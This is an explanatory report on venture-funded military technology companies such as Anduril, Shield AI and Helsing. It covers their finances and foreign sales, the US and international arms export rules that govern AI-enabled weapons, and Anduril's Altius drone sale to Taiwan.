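# Venture-funded defense technology firms and the norms governing military AI exports

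## Venture-backed arms makers, prime contractors and the rules on arms exports

Venture-backed defense firms are arms and military software companies that raise most of their money from investors who expect fast growth and a sale or stock listing within several years. Since 2017 several of them, including Anduril, Shield AI and Helsing, have begun selling drones, autonomy software and loitering munitions (armed drones that wait over an area before diving onto a target) to foreign governments. They compete with the prime contractors, or primes, the established companies that hold the main contracts for large weapons programs such as fighter jets and submarines. The primes include Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. The same laws require both groups to get government permission to export.

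The rise of venture-backed arms makers overlaps with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which raised demand for drones from makers of every kind. This makes it hard to separate the changes the venture-backed firms have brought to the arms trade from those the war would have caused without them.

### The companies

Palmer Luckey, the creator of the Oculus virtual-reality headset, started Anduril in June 2017 with a group that included Brian Schimpf, its chief executive, and Trae Stephens, a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund. Anduril's first product, according to Garfinkle's *Inside Anduril* (2026), was a solar-powered surveillance tower that US Customs and Border Protection now uses on the border. The software in those towers grew into Lattice, which merges data from many sensors, including other manufacturers', into one picture of a battlefield. The company sells products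 built around Lattice, including counter-drone systems, the Altius attack drone, the Barracuda missile and Ghost Shark, an autonomous submarine for the Australian navy. Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz led its most recent funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). Anduril is not publicly traded but hopes to list its shares within two years, according to Salley's *Anduril says Wall Street is next* (2026).

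Shield AI, a San Diego company founded in 2015, sells Hivemind, software that flies aircraft autonomously, and the V-BAT, a surveillance drone that has flown operations in Ukraine. It is also developing a combat drone, the X-BAT. Its latest investors differ from typical venture capitalists. Mathews (2026) reports in *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue* that the private equity firm Advent International and the bank JPMorganChase co-led the round, and that Blackstone added $500 million in preferred equity, shares that in this case pay a fixed return.

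Saronic, a Texas company, builds uncrewed surface vessels. It says they range from the 24-foot Corsair to the 180-foot Marauder. Andreessen Horowitz was an early backer, and the company holds a $392 million production contract with the US Navy.

The two German companies, Helsing and Quantum Systems, are based in Munich. Helsing, founded in 2021, sells the HX-2 strike drone and Altra, a battlefield software package, and has proposed an autonomous fighter jet, the CA-1. Its investors include Spotify founder Daniel Ek's investment company, Prima Materia, and the American firms General Catalyst and Lightspeed. Ek and Tom Enders, a former head of Airbus, co-chair the board, and Defense News' *Helsing raises $1.8 billion in Europe's biggest defense startup round* (2026) describes the company as still predominantly European-owned. Quantum Systems makes reconnaissance drones, which flew more than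 19,000 missions in Ukraine in 2025, and unlike Anduril it is already profitable. Blackstone, Noteus, Airbus and Advent led a funding round for the company in July 2026. Großwald's *Quantum Systems Raises USD 1.2 Billion at an USD 8 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that the company used the round to tidy up its shareholder register, which removed an obstacle to building armed drones.

Venture-backed arms makers have small revenues next to the prime contractors, whatever their valuations. The latest annual ranking from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026), lists Lockheed Martin first, with arms revenues of $68.3 billion. Anduril came 80th with $2.0 billion, after growing 115 percent in a single year. Shield AI's own projections imply revenue of roughly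 $300 million in 2025, far too little for a place on the list.

Lockheed Martin makes the F-35 fighter, RTX makes the Patriot air defense system and the Tomahawk missile, and Northrop Grumman makes the B-21 bomber. Britain's BAE Systems builds nuclear submarines and a large share of the Eurofighter Typhoon. Defense News' *Defense firms soar on ample military spending, testing manufacturing schemes* (2026), a ranking that counts slightly differently, lists annual defense revenue of $46 billion for RTX and $37 billion for Northrop Grumman. SIPRI ranked BAE Systems fourth in the world for 2024. All four companies are publicly traded.

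Apart from size, the two groups differ in who pays to develop a weapon. A prime typically develops a major system to a government's specification and largely with that government's money. Anduril develops a product with its investors' money and then looks for buyers. Its sales pitch is that it can deliver in two years what would take a prime five. The record of its Altius drones is a reason to treat that claim with caution. The drones reportedly crashed or missed their targets in Ukraine, and Ukrainian forces largely stopped using them, though Anduril disputes that they stopped. Schimpf conceded to Garfinkle that a drone designed for launch from aircraft did not match what Ukraine needed.

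The use of AI distinguishes the groups less clearly. SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026) notes that BAE Systems and RTX are both building more AI into their products. Helsing also supplies its software to Saab and Rheinmetall, two long-established European arms makers.

Two companies don't fit fully into either group. Palantir, which sells software for combining and analyzing data, was built with venture money, and Schimpf spent a decade there before Anduril. But its shares have traded publicly since 2020, so its early investors have already had the payoff that Anduril's are waiting for. It also makes no weapons. It entered the SIPRI ranking in 93rd place, with $1.4 billion in arms revenues, by selling the US Army software for command, intelligence analysis and operational decisions. Palantir is best treated as a mature venture-backed firm, useful for comparison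 because it shows what such a company does once it answers to public shareholders.

General Atomics, the California company that makes the Predator and Reaper drones, is privately held but belongs with the primes in this comparison. The Blue family has owned it since 1986, and no venture fund is waiting to cash out. It has also sold large armed drones abroad for years, under the same rules that the newcomers now face. In 2024, however, the US Air Force picked it and Anduril, ahead of Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to develop uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters.

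### Three kinds of weapon

An AI-enabled weapon uses machine learning for tasks such as navigation, target recognition or coordination with other weapons, whether or not a human approves each attack. One example is Helsing's HX-2, whose onboard software lets it recognize and follow a target after jamming has cut its radio link. The company says a human operator keeps control of the critical decisions.

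An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The clearest example, the Harpy, predates the current AI boom. Israel Aerospace Industries developed it decades ago to search an area for radar signals and dive onto whatever emits them. The crew chooses where and when to launch it, but nobody approves the particular radar it hits. It finds targets with a radar-seeking sensor and preset rules, and does not need machine learning.

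A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. AeroVironment's Switchblade 300, which a soldier can carry in a backpack, sends video to an operator who picks the target and can call off the attack.

These terms overlap, and arguments about exports often mistakenly use them interchangeably. "Loitering munition" describes how a weapon flies and strikes, "autonomous" describes what it does without a person, and "AI-enabled" describes its software. The Harpy is both a loitering munition and an autonomous weapon system. The HX-2 is AI-enabled, and the investment research firm Sacra describes it as a loitering munition, but it is not an autonomous weapon system because an operator decides on the strike. A software update could make it one without visibly changing the drone.

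Some of what these companies export is not a weapon in any of the three senses. The Maven Smart System, a Pentagon project involving Palantir, carries no warhead, but according to Naharnet's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high, especially AI companies* (2026), the US military used it to identify targets in strikes on Iran from February 2026.

### How the United States authorizes an arms export

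An American weapon can reach a foreign military by two routes. In a Foreign Military Sale (FMS), the US government buys the weapon and resells it. In a Direct Commercial Sale (DCS), the company sells it directly, under a State Department license.

A Foreign Military Sale (FMS) begins when a foreign government sends a letter of request to US officials, often through the American embassy. The State Department decides whether the sale fits US foreign policy. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon office that runs the program, then works out price, training and delivery dates with the military service that knows the weapon. If the sale is large enough, the administration notifies Congress. The buyer signs a letter of offer and pays a deposit, and the US government places an order with the manufacturer much as it would for its own forces. The buyer and the manufacturer each have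 a contract with the US government rather than with each other.

In a direct commercial sale (DCS), the company finds the customer and negotiates the price. It must register with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, then apply there for a license naming the goods, the buyer and the intended use. The directorate consults the Pentagon and other offices and can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. For more sensitive equipment, the foreign government also signs a certificate promising not to pass the goods on. If the company wants to share know-how or have the weapon built abroad, it needs approval for a separate agreement. A DCS can be quicker and lets the company set its own terms, but the company has to handle the licensing itself. Some sensitive weapons are available only through Foreign Military Sales (FMS).

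The export rules that apply to a sale are a separate matter from the route it takes. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover everything on the US Munitions List, which includes weapons, their specially designed parts, related software and technical data, and services such as training. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and less sensitive military items. An armed drone falls under ITAR, while a small camera drone that a farmer could buy normally falls under EAR. Under ITAR, an engineer who shows controlled technical data to a foreign colleague in California has made an export, even though nothing has left the country. This rule affects everyday office work at companies whose main product is code.

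The US government keeps some control over American weapons after they are delivered. The Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind ITAR, limits what buyers may do with the weapons and forbids third-party transfer (passing them on to someone else) without US permission. Officials also check on delivered weapons, a practice known as end-use monitoring, and add security conditions for some drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025).

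The administration must notify Congress of large arms sales and then wait before going ahead. Under the thresholds that applied in 2025, this covered proposed sales of $14 million or more in major defense equipment, or $50 million or more in defense articles and services overall, and the wait was 30 days. For NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, the thresholds were $25 million and $100 million, and the wait was 15 days. The same thresholds applied to Foreign Military Sales and direct commercial sales. The State Department first shows a proposed sale informally to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees, whose objections can hold it up for months. Congress's formal power is weaker, because the president can veto a joint resolution against a sale. Congress has never stopped a sale by joint resolution.

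An order for a single fighter jet crosses a dollar threshold that an order for a hundred small drones may not reach, because the drones are much cheaper.

Helsing, Quantum Systems and BAE Systems are subject first to their own governments' export rules. Germany licenses exports under its War Weapons Control Act and its Foreign Trade and Payments Act, and Britain does so through its Department for Business and Trade. If a European drone contains a part controlled under ITAR, the US arms export rules, its maker generally also needs US consent before selling it to a third country, so some European manufacturers advertise products as "ITAR-free."

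### The international rules

Several agreements among governments sit above these national systems. They differ considerably in the commitments they contain and in whether they are legally binding.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) dates from 1987 and has 35 partner countries. Its purpose is to prevent the spread of systems that can deliver nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it classifies missiles and drones by range and payload. According to the Congressional Research Service, Category I covers complete systems that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Partners agree to a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these systems, whatever their purpose, and never to export the factories that make them. Partners rarely approve a Category I export, and when they do, they must obtain a binding promise from the buyer's government not to retransfer the system or copies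 of it. They have much more latitude over Category II exports, which include drones that can fly 300 km with a payload under 500 kg.

The Reaper is a Category I system. Anduril advertises a range of more than 900 km and a payload of about 45 kg for its Barracuda-500, which would put it in Category II. The HX-2's range of around 100 km is below both range limits. The regime covers both armed and unarmed drones and does not classify them by how they find their targets.

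The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and has 42 participating states, covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. Its members agree on a control list for each and undertake to require export licenses for the listed items. They also tell one another about certain arms deliveries to countries outside the group. Each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Changes to the lists need consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block them.

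The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, covers eight classes of conventional arms, from battle tanks and combat aircraft to small arms. Member governments may not authorize a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo, or one that they know would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, they must assess the risk that the weapons will contribute to serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, and refuse if that risk is "overriding". The treaty leaves the exporting government to make this assessment and decide what counts as overriding.

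The European Union's common rules are the most detailed. Common Position 2008/944, which the member states adopted in 2008, sets eight criteria for every license application. Four of them can require a refusal, for example where there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the equipment for internal repression or for aggression against another country. Governments must weigh the other four, which include the risk that the weapons will be diverted to others and whether the buyer can afford them. Member states inform one another of refusals, and a government that wants to approve a sale another member recently refused must first consult that member.

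| Agreement | Legal force | United States | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Political commitment | Partner | Partner | Partner |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Political commitment | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Binding on states that have joined | Signed in 2013, never ratified | Party | Party |
| EU Common Position | Binding on EU members, which apply it themselves | Outside | Bound | Outside since leaving the EU |

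None of the four legally binds the United States, home of Anduril, Shield AI, Saronic and three of the four primes in this comparison. American statute binds those companies. It overlaps with the voluntary lists because governments copy the lists into their own law, and the Arms Export Control Act requires the State Department to keep a list of MTCR items. But a government that has only made a political commitment can reinterpret it on its own, as the United States did in 2020. After its partners had spent about three years discussing its proposals to relax the rules, it announced that it would treat some large drones that fly slower than 800 km per hour as Category II.

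### Norms

That episode also shows why the subject includes norms as well as law. A norm is an expectation that states share about proper conduct, whether or not it is written into law. No court could have penalized the United States for exporting large drones in 2017, but the US government spent those years seeking its partners' agreement. When it then acted alone, it presented the change as a way of applying the regime's categories. These efforts suggest that it believed other states held the expectation.

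Sales figures alone are poor evidence about norms. A rise in drone exports may mean that governments now consider such sales proper, or only that more governments are at war and buying drones. Government statements are better evidence because they show whether an exporter feels it has to justify a sale, which reasons it gives, and whether other states object.

Exports of AI-enabled weapons are subject to two sets of expectations. The first concerns who may receive weapons, including embargoes, the buyer's human rights record and the risk of resale. The second concerns how much a weapon may decide without a human. A sale can meet one set and violate the other. Selling a remotely piloted drone to a government that bombs its own towns raises concerns about the buyer but not about autonomy. If a stable democracy buys the Harpy, a loitering munition that can find and attack radars on its own,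 the main concern is the weapon's autonomy.

The four agreements cover recipients, the risk of misuse, and range and payload, but none limits autonomy. Expectations about autonomy have developed elsewhere, in United Nations talks in Geneva and in national policies such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. For sales abroad, it refers officials to the existing technology security reviews, which mainly assess whether sensitive American technology would leak.

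## How venture funding affects the need for foreign sales

US export law treats Anduril and Lockheed Martin the same way, but their investors make money differently. Lockheed pays its shareholders while they hold the stock and can satisfy them without growing very fast. Anduril's investors get nothing until they sell their shares, and the price then depends on how much the company has grown. Venture-backed firms are therefore under pressure to grow. It is less clear whether they need foreign customers to do so, or need them more than the prime contractors do, partly because Anduril and Shield AI don't publish their foreign revenue.

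### How a venture fund makes its money

A venture firm raises a fund from pension funds, insurers, sovereign wealth funds and rich individuals to buy stakes in young companies. In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2025) describes the usual terms. The fund's managers charge 2 to 3 percent of the portfolio's value each year and keep 20 to 30 percent of the gains. They have about 10 to 12 years to turn the stakes into cash, which investors call the exit, by listing a company on the stock market or selling it to a larger one.

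Most of a venture fund's investments do poorly, and Schwarz cites an estimate that 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of returns. Suppose a $100 million fund spreads its money evenly and aims to return $300 million. The best 6 percent of its deals, which cost $6 million, would have to return $180 million, or 30 times what the fund invested in them. If the fund aimed for $500 million, they would have to return 50 times that investment. The fund can't know in advance which companies will do this well, so it wants every company it backs to try for that kind of growth.

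Exits are harder in defense than in software. One industry analysis that Schwarz quotes puts a typical software acquisition at "10X or 15X" and a defense acquisition at 1X or 2X. The buyer of a defense startup is usually a prime contractor, whose shareholders object if it pays a higher multiple for the startup than its own stock trades at. The alternative is a stock listing, which only about 1 percent of startups reach. A defense investor who wants software-like returns therefore needs a company that becomes very large on its own.

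A prime's finances work on a slower cycle. On a big development program, the government commonly reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee, so the company loses little if the weapon never enters production. Primes earn thin margins on very large revenue. Lockheed made a net profit of about $5 billion on revenue of $75 billion in 2025, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美軍事科技新創安杜里爾估值飆升 潛力 IPO 引市場矚目* (2026). Primes pass much of their profit to shareholders as dividends or use it to buy back their own shares, which gives each remaining share a larger claim on the company. A shareholder can therefore do well over ten years even if the company barely grows.

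A startup also has to keep raising money before the exit. In *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, Schwarz (2026) writes that investors typically want progress within 18 to 24 months, in time for the next funding round. Two founders of the Pentagon's startup office, whom she quotes in the earlier paper, say that most Pentagon contracts took 18 to 24 months to finalize, too long for a chief executive who needs revenue to show investors. A foreign order could provide revenue in the meantime, but it first needs a license or a government-to-government agreement, so it is not reliably faster.

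Estimates of venture investment in defense vary widely. *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) gives two totals for that year, $49.1 billion from PitchBook (up from $27.2 billion in 2024) and $17.9 billion from CB Insights (up from $7.3 billion). Both include companies with civilian as well as military customers, but the two providers define the sector differently, and PitchBook includes firms whose main markets are civilian. Crunchbase counts only $8.8 billion for 2025 and nearly $13.6 billion from January to mid-May 2026, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. Anduril, Shield AI and Saronic together raised $8.75 billion in that part of 2026, almost two thirds of Crunchbase's total if it counted their rounds in full.

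### What Anduril's valuation assumes

Investors valued Anduril at $61 billion in May 2026. The company had revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025 and projects at least $4.3 billion for 2026, but it is still losing money, according to the Financial Times' *Defence tech start-up Anduril calls for reset of US arms export controls*. Anduril showed prospective investors forecasts of a $1.2 billion operating loss in 2026 and no profit before 2030, even on an adjusted measure excluding interest, taxes and depreciation, according to The Information's *Anduril Forecasts More Than $4 Billion in Sales, $1 Billion in Losses*.

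Companies without profits are usually valued by their price-to-sales multiple, which is a company's value divided by its annual revenue. Anduril's was 28 on 2025 revenue and 14 on projected 2026 revenue. Lockheed's was 1.7, based on its 2025 revenue and the July 2026 market value of $130 billion reported in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026). Shield AI's multiples are higher than Anduril's. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was valued at $12.7 billion in March, more than double its previous valuation.

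| Company and date | Valuation | Multiple of 2025 revenue | Multiple of projected 2026 revenue | Revenue needed at three times sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril, May 2026 | $61 billion | 28 | 14 | $20 billion |
| Anduril, October 2026 | $90 billion | 41 | 21 | $30 billion |
| Shield AI, March 2026 | $12.7 billion | about 42 | about 24 | $4.2 billion |
| Lockheed Martin, July 2026 | $130 billion | 1.7 | – | $43 billion (actual 2025 revenue: $75 billion) |

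Three times sales is a generous multiple for an arms maker. At Lockheed's multiple, Anduril would need about $35 billion in revenue to be worth $61 billion. But Anduril might merit a higher multiple than Lockheed if it ends up with higher profit margins, as software companies often do.

Suppose the revenue target is $20 billion. Anduril would reach it in 2029 if its revenue keeps doubling every year, in 2030 at 50 percent annual growth, and in 2033 at 25 percent. Continued doubling is conceivable for a company whose revenue was roughly $236 million as recently as 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anduril's defense industry insurgency*, but it gets harder as revenue grows.

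Annual revenue of $20 billion would only justify the price investors paid in May. An investor who bought then and wants to triple the money needs Anduril to be worth $183 billion, well above Lockheed's value today. If Anduril is valued at three times sales, that requires $61 billion in annual revenue, about four fifths of Lockheed's total revenue in 2025. The revenue needed is somewhat higher, since Anduril will probably issue more shares. Schimpf told Garfinkle that Anduril "could be a trillion-dollar company."

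Anduril's valuation rose from $61 billion in May to $90 billion in October, when it let current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of their shares, according to Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*. In July Jeans and Wang reported talks about a funding round at a valuation of roughly $100 billion. Under one proposal, investors would commit to buying more shares at a higher valuation within a year, possibly on condition that Anduril met certain financial benchmarks. Anduril said it had made no decision. Such terms would turn the general pressure to grow into a specific target with a deadline.

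The limited life of venture funds also adds pressure to list. Founders Fund supplied seed money when Anduril started in 2017, so a fund with a life of 10 to 12 years would want to cash out between 2027 and 2029, before the company expects to make a profit. Schimpf is in no hurry to list. In *Anduril CEO Brian Schimpf says economic warfare is the 'new normal'* (Lazarus, 2026), he said that shares tend to do badly for three years if a company lists during a hype cycle, when growth is slowing, or when it is more than two years from profitability. He acknowledged the hype cycle, and on Anduril's own forecasts the profitability condition also applies until 2028. Employee share sales like the one in October ease the pressure to list by giving staff cash while the company stays private. Funds can also sell private shares to other investors, so the 10-to-12-year limit is less strict than it sounds.

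Schimpf said there is "a bit of a bubble" in defense technology, with some companies raising money at valuations of 50 or even 100 times their expected revenue. He expects about 90 percent of the returns in a fashionable field to go to the top two companies. If he is right, many of the smaller firms now looking for customers abroad will never justify their valuations, even with foreign sales.

### How much of it the Pentagon could buy

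Schwarz puts the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2025 at just under $850 billion. $20 billion is about 2.4 percent of that, and about a fifth of the $100 billion or more that the five largest American contractors share each year. In principle, Anduril could reach $20 billion without selling anything abroad if it took business from those contractors or if Congress kept raising the budget.

Its existing contracts fall well short of what the May valuation requires. The largest, a March 2026 deal with the US Army, is worth up to $20 billion over ten years. Even if the Army spends the full amount, that averages $2 billion a year, a tenth of what is needed. A Navy contract for submarine components, worth up to $2.9 billion, comes with a new shipyard that will not start production until around 2030.

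When an employee asked Schimpf about Anduril's reliance on so few customers, he answered, "We have just outrageously concentrated business." Part of his remedy, Garfinkle reports, is to win small deals that may grow into larger ones. His growth plan also includes selling the Altius drone in volume to Taiwan and Ukraine, which is direct evidence that the company counts on foreign buyers for at least one product. But he pointed to demand at home when answering critics who say that Anduril's market is too small because only the US government and its allies can buy. He replied in *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) that the Pentagon "is not one monolithic entity" and that its many branches behave like separate customers.

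The home market seems less likely to be enough at the higher targets. Tripling the May investors' money would take $61 billion in revenue, about 7 percent of the 2025 budget request. To earn that at home, Anduril would have to become as important to the Pentagon as Lockheed is now. Selling abroad would be an obvious way to avoid relying entirely on that outcome.

### Whether venture capital changes how militaries behave

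Schwarz argues that venture investors need a market that moves as fast as they do, and that they set out to change the defense market because it did not. Startups learn to value speed over efficiency and to accept mistakes as part of growing, a method that the investor Reid Hoffman named "blitzscaling." In her account, the military then picks up the same habits. They are more dangerous there, because a failed weapon can kill civilians, whereas a failed consumer product loses investors money and annoys customers.

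Her evidence includes actions by investors and founders as well as changes at the Pentagon. In 2016 Palantir sued the US Army, saying a contract competition had shut it out. It won the suit and later secured the $823 million contract. Investors also lobbied and hired former officials. The Pentagon made more use of "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that skip the normal purchasing rules and carry less oversight. Its 2022 guidebook on prototypes recommended failing fast and cheaply. In 2023 it launched Replicator, a program to buy thousands of small autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. The same year, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, said at an Andreessen Horowitz event that "moving fast and breaking things" was necessary to win wars, but that this must not include breaking the law or violating the Constitution.

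Schwarz's case is strongest on purchasing, where she can point to specific contracts and rules. It is harder to show that investors caused the changes. The Pentagon opened its office for working with startups in 2015, before Anduril existed, and the officials behind Replicator said its purpose was to counter China's larger forces. The war in Ukraine gave them another reason to want cheap drones quickly. Much of the remaining evidence is about language, and generals may talk like investors without changing how they buy weapons. Her warnings about the battlefield, including that militaries will field flawed AI products, are mostly predictions. Schwarz grants that defense purchasing might benefit from reform and that some of the industry's promises could come true.

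Her paper examines the US market, not exports, but its findings may weaken the idea that startups need foreign sales. If investors have succeeded in reshaping Pentagon purchasing to suit their companies, those companies should find more of their growth at home.

She addresses foreign sales more directly in her 2026 essay, where she argues that use in Ukraine lets a startup call its weapon battle-tested, which raises its valuation, so a foreign customer at war is worth more to investors than the money it pays. The incentive clearly exists, but use in Ukraine hasn't reliably helped startups. The Wall Street Journal reported that most small drones from American startups performed badly there, disappointing companies that had hoped for this credential. Anduril's valuation doubled in May 2026 despite the trouble with Altius in Ukraine, which suggests that its investors cared more about the Pentagon's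 orders.

The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, is more concerned with the speed of adoption. Its brief *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* warns that investors in a hurry could push AI-controlled weapons into service before anyone has tested them properly. It compares these weapons to earlier technologies that were supposed to transform war. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target, but Congress's auditors found that the air campaign had used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed. The brief also objects to the secrecy of privately held firms, which do not have to publish annual reports and may have foreign governments among their backers. At the time, Saudi Arabia was discussing a partnership with Andreessen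 Horowitz as part of a planned $40 billion investment in AI. The institute wants Congress to make startups disclose their investors and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress closed in 1995.

*Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation*, by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, draws on Schwarz to make a similar case, and adds that investors and industry can shape a weapons program before a government has decided what it needs. Its example is Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense system.

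The companies reply that taxpayers are better off when someone else pays for development. Luckey describes Anduril as a "defense product company" that removes the risk from a weapon before a government buys it, according to Built In's *Anduril's AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever*. Shield AI's *Scaling What Works, Building What's Next* (2026), a letter to staff from its chief executive, Gary Steele, makes the same point: "Private capital allows us to fund innovation ahead of demand." The Quincy Institute's own brief provides the best support for this reply. Rebellion Defense, a software startup with $150 million in venture money and a $1 billion valuation, failed to win the Pentagon contract it had been counting on, and its investors bore the entire loss, whereas the public usually pays when a prime contractor's program fails. The institute answers that the government would feel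 pressure to rescue a startup it depended on.

The reply is right about weapons that fail before anyone buys them, but when a weapon succeeds, investors expect its price to repay their development money plus a return for the risk. The Washington Examiner puts Anduril's margins at 40 to 45 percent, against 8 to 10 percent for traditional contractors. The two figures probably aren't measured on the same basis, since Anduril forecasts a $1.2 billion loss and so can't be keeping 40 percent of its revenue after all expenses. Still, they suggest that Anduril charges well above what each unit costs to make.

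Luckey's estimate that Anduril will save taxpayers hundreds of billions of dollars a year is not credible. The Pentagon requested $148 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation in 2025, so taxpayers would not save that much even if private investors paid for all of it. Anduril also doesn't always fund its own development. Albergotti lists a $159 million Army contract to develop a night-vision and mixed-reality system, the kind of arrangement that prime contractors have relied on for decades.

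### Foreign shares of revenue

The prime contractors depend heavily on foreign customers. International sales make up about 35 percent of Boeing's defense revenue, 27 percent of Lockheed's and 14 percent of Northrop Grumman's, according to Sacra's *America First vs. American Dynamism*. Sacra's *Anduril localizes US tech for Europe* uses the companies' 2024 annual reports and gives slightly different figures of about 31 percent for Boeing's defense division and 29 and 32 percent for two of Lockheed's divisions.

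Anduril publishes no comparable figure. It names customers in Australia, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and South Korea, but not what they pay in total. In a letter quoted in Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026), Schimpf told investors that Anduril's first foreign program of record, meaning one with its own line in a military's long-term budget, is with the Australian navy. Albergotti puts that contract at $1.1 billion. Spread evenly over five years, it would bring in $220 million a year, a tenth of Anduril's 2025 revenue. Sales to the other countries would add an unknown amount. Sacra's *Anduril at $1B/yr* gives an older estimate of $1.2 billion in US contracts, which is at least consistent with a business that sells mostly at home.

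Shield AI is no more open about its foreign sales. Steele's letter mentions a "growing international business" without giving its size. According to Fortune (2025), Romania, Indonesia and Japan have bought the company's surveillance drones, and Steele plans to increase revenue by 70 to 100 percent a year until it reaches $1 billion. Sacra's *Shield AI Expands International Defense Sales* forecasts that foreign sales will become a larger share of the total.

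The published figures don't support the claim that American startups depend on exports more than the prime contractors do, and startups may well depend on them less for now. Prime contractors also have strong reasons to sell abroad. Lockheed has relied on foreign orders to keep its F-16 production line open since the US Air Force received its last F-16 in 2005.

A better argument for the claim is about future growth. A startup that paid to develop a weapon has to recover the cost from buyers, and every foreign order spreads that cost over more units, whereas a prime has less to recover if its government paid for the development. The startup also has to multiply its revenue within a few years, while a prime can survive a period of low budgets. If Anduril reached $20 billion in revenue with Lockheed's 27 percent foreign share, it would be selling about $5.4 billion a year abroad, more than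 its total projected revenue for 2026. Anduril could therefore become a major exporter without depending on exports any more than Lockheed does.

The case that venture funding increases the need for foreign sales is stronger for European firms, because no European government spends close to what the Pentagon does. Helsing was reportedly seeking a valuation of $18 billion in May 2026, according to Resilience Media. At three times sales, that would require $6 billion in annual revenue, which is a lot to expect from Germany alone. Many of the extra customers would be Germany's neighbors and allies, but a Helsing sale to Denmark is still an export. Anduril can sell to the US Army, Navy and Marine Corps without an export license.

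## Who buys from the new firms, and how the sales are approved

Every foreign sale of a weapon needs the approval of at least one government. Among the venture-backed firms, the best-documented example is Anduril's sale of 291 Altius loitering munitions to Taiwan, because the United States published an outline of the sale in advance and Taiwan's press has followed the deliveries closely.

### From request to delivery in Taiwan

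The Altius 600M-V weighs about 12 kg and launches from a tube on a vehicle, ship or aircraft. Its main targets are armored vehicles and fortifications. Kadidal's *Taiwan acquires first batch of Altius-600M loitering munitions* cites Anduril's published figures of a 440 km range and more than four hours in the air. A Taiwanese report, 蕃新聞's *陸軍無人機比武秀「雙機協同攻擊」 Altius系列將再買2032架* (2026), gives 200 km and about 90 minutes. These figures may be lower because a warhead leaves less weight for batteries.

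The sale was a Foreign Military Sale, with the US government acting as intermediary. The formal buyer was the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, Taiwan's de facto embassy, since Washington has no formal diplomatic relations with the island. In *U.S. to Supply Taiwan With Attack Drones*, Klare (2024) quotes a Taipei defense analyst who said the US government took about nine months to decide, which would put the request in the autumn of 2023.

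The State Department approved the sale on June 18, 2024, and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) notified Congress the same day. DSCA's notice, *Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States* (2024), covers up to 291 drones with launchers, trailers, ground stations, spare parts and training, at an estimated $300 million. None of it counted as major defense equipment, but the total exceeded the $50 million threshold for notifying Congress. Congress did not object within the 30 days allowed.

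The $300 million was a maximum. Taiwan budgeted about NT$5.7 billion (roughly $180 million) for the Altius drones and a batch of smaller Switchblade drones together, according to 蕃新聞. The American notices had allowed twice that amount for the two.

*Abrams and ALTIUS Delivered, But Further Delays Emerge* (O'Connor, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) explains that production would normally have had to wait for Taiwan's signature and first payment. Anduril says it built the drones "at financial risk," which usually means a company spends its own money before a contract covers the cost. The first batch reached Taiwan by August 4, 2025, less than 14 months after the notice and, by Anduril's account, within six months of the contract's signing. That dates the contract to about February 2025. Taiwan had received all 291 drones by March 18, 2026.

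Anduril hasn't published how many drones it built before it had a contract, so the size of its financial risk is unknown. The risk was probably modest, because Washington had already approved the sale and the same product had other buyers. In March 2025 Britain ordered nearly £30 million worth of Altius drones to give to Ukraine, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Approves $1.1 Billion ALTIUS Loitering Munition Package*.

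Venture money made it easier to build the Altius before the customer had signed, and so did the weapon's low price. Even at the $300 million ceiling, each Altius cost about $1 million, including its share of the launchers and training. The F-16 fighters that Taiwan is buying from Lockheed Martin cost about $120 million each on the same basis, and few companies would build something that expensive without a signed contract.

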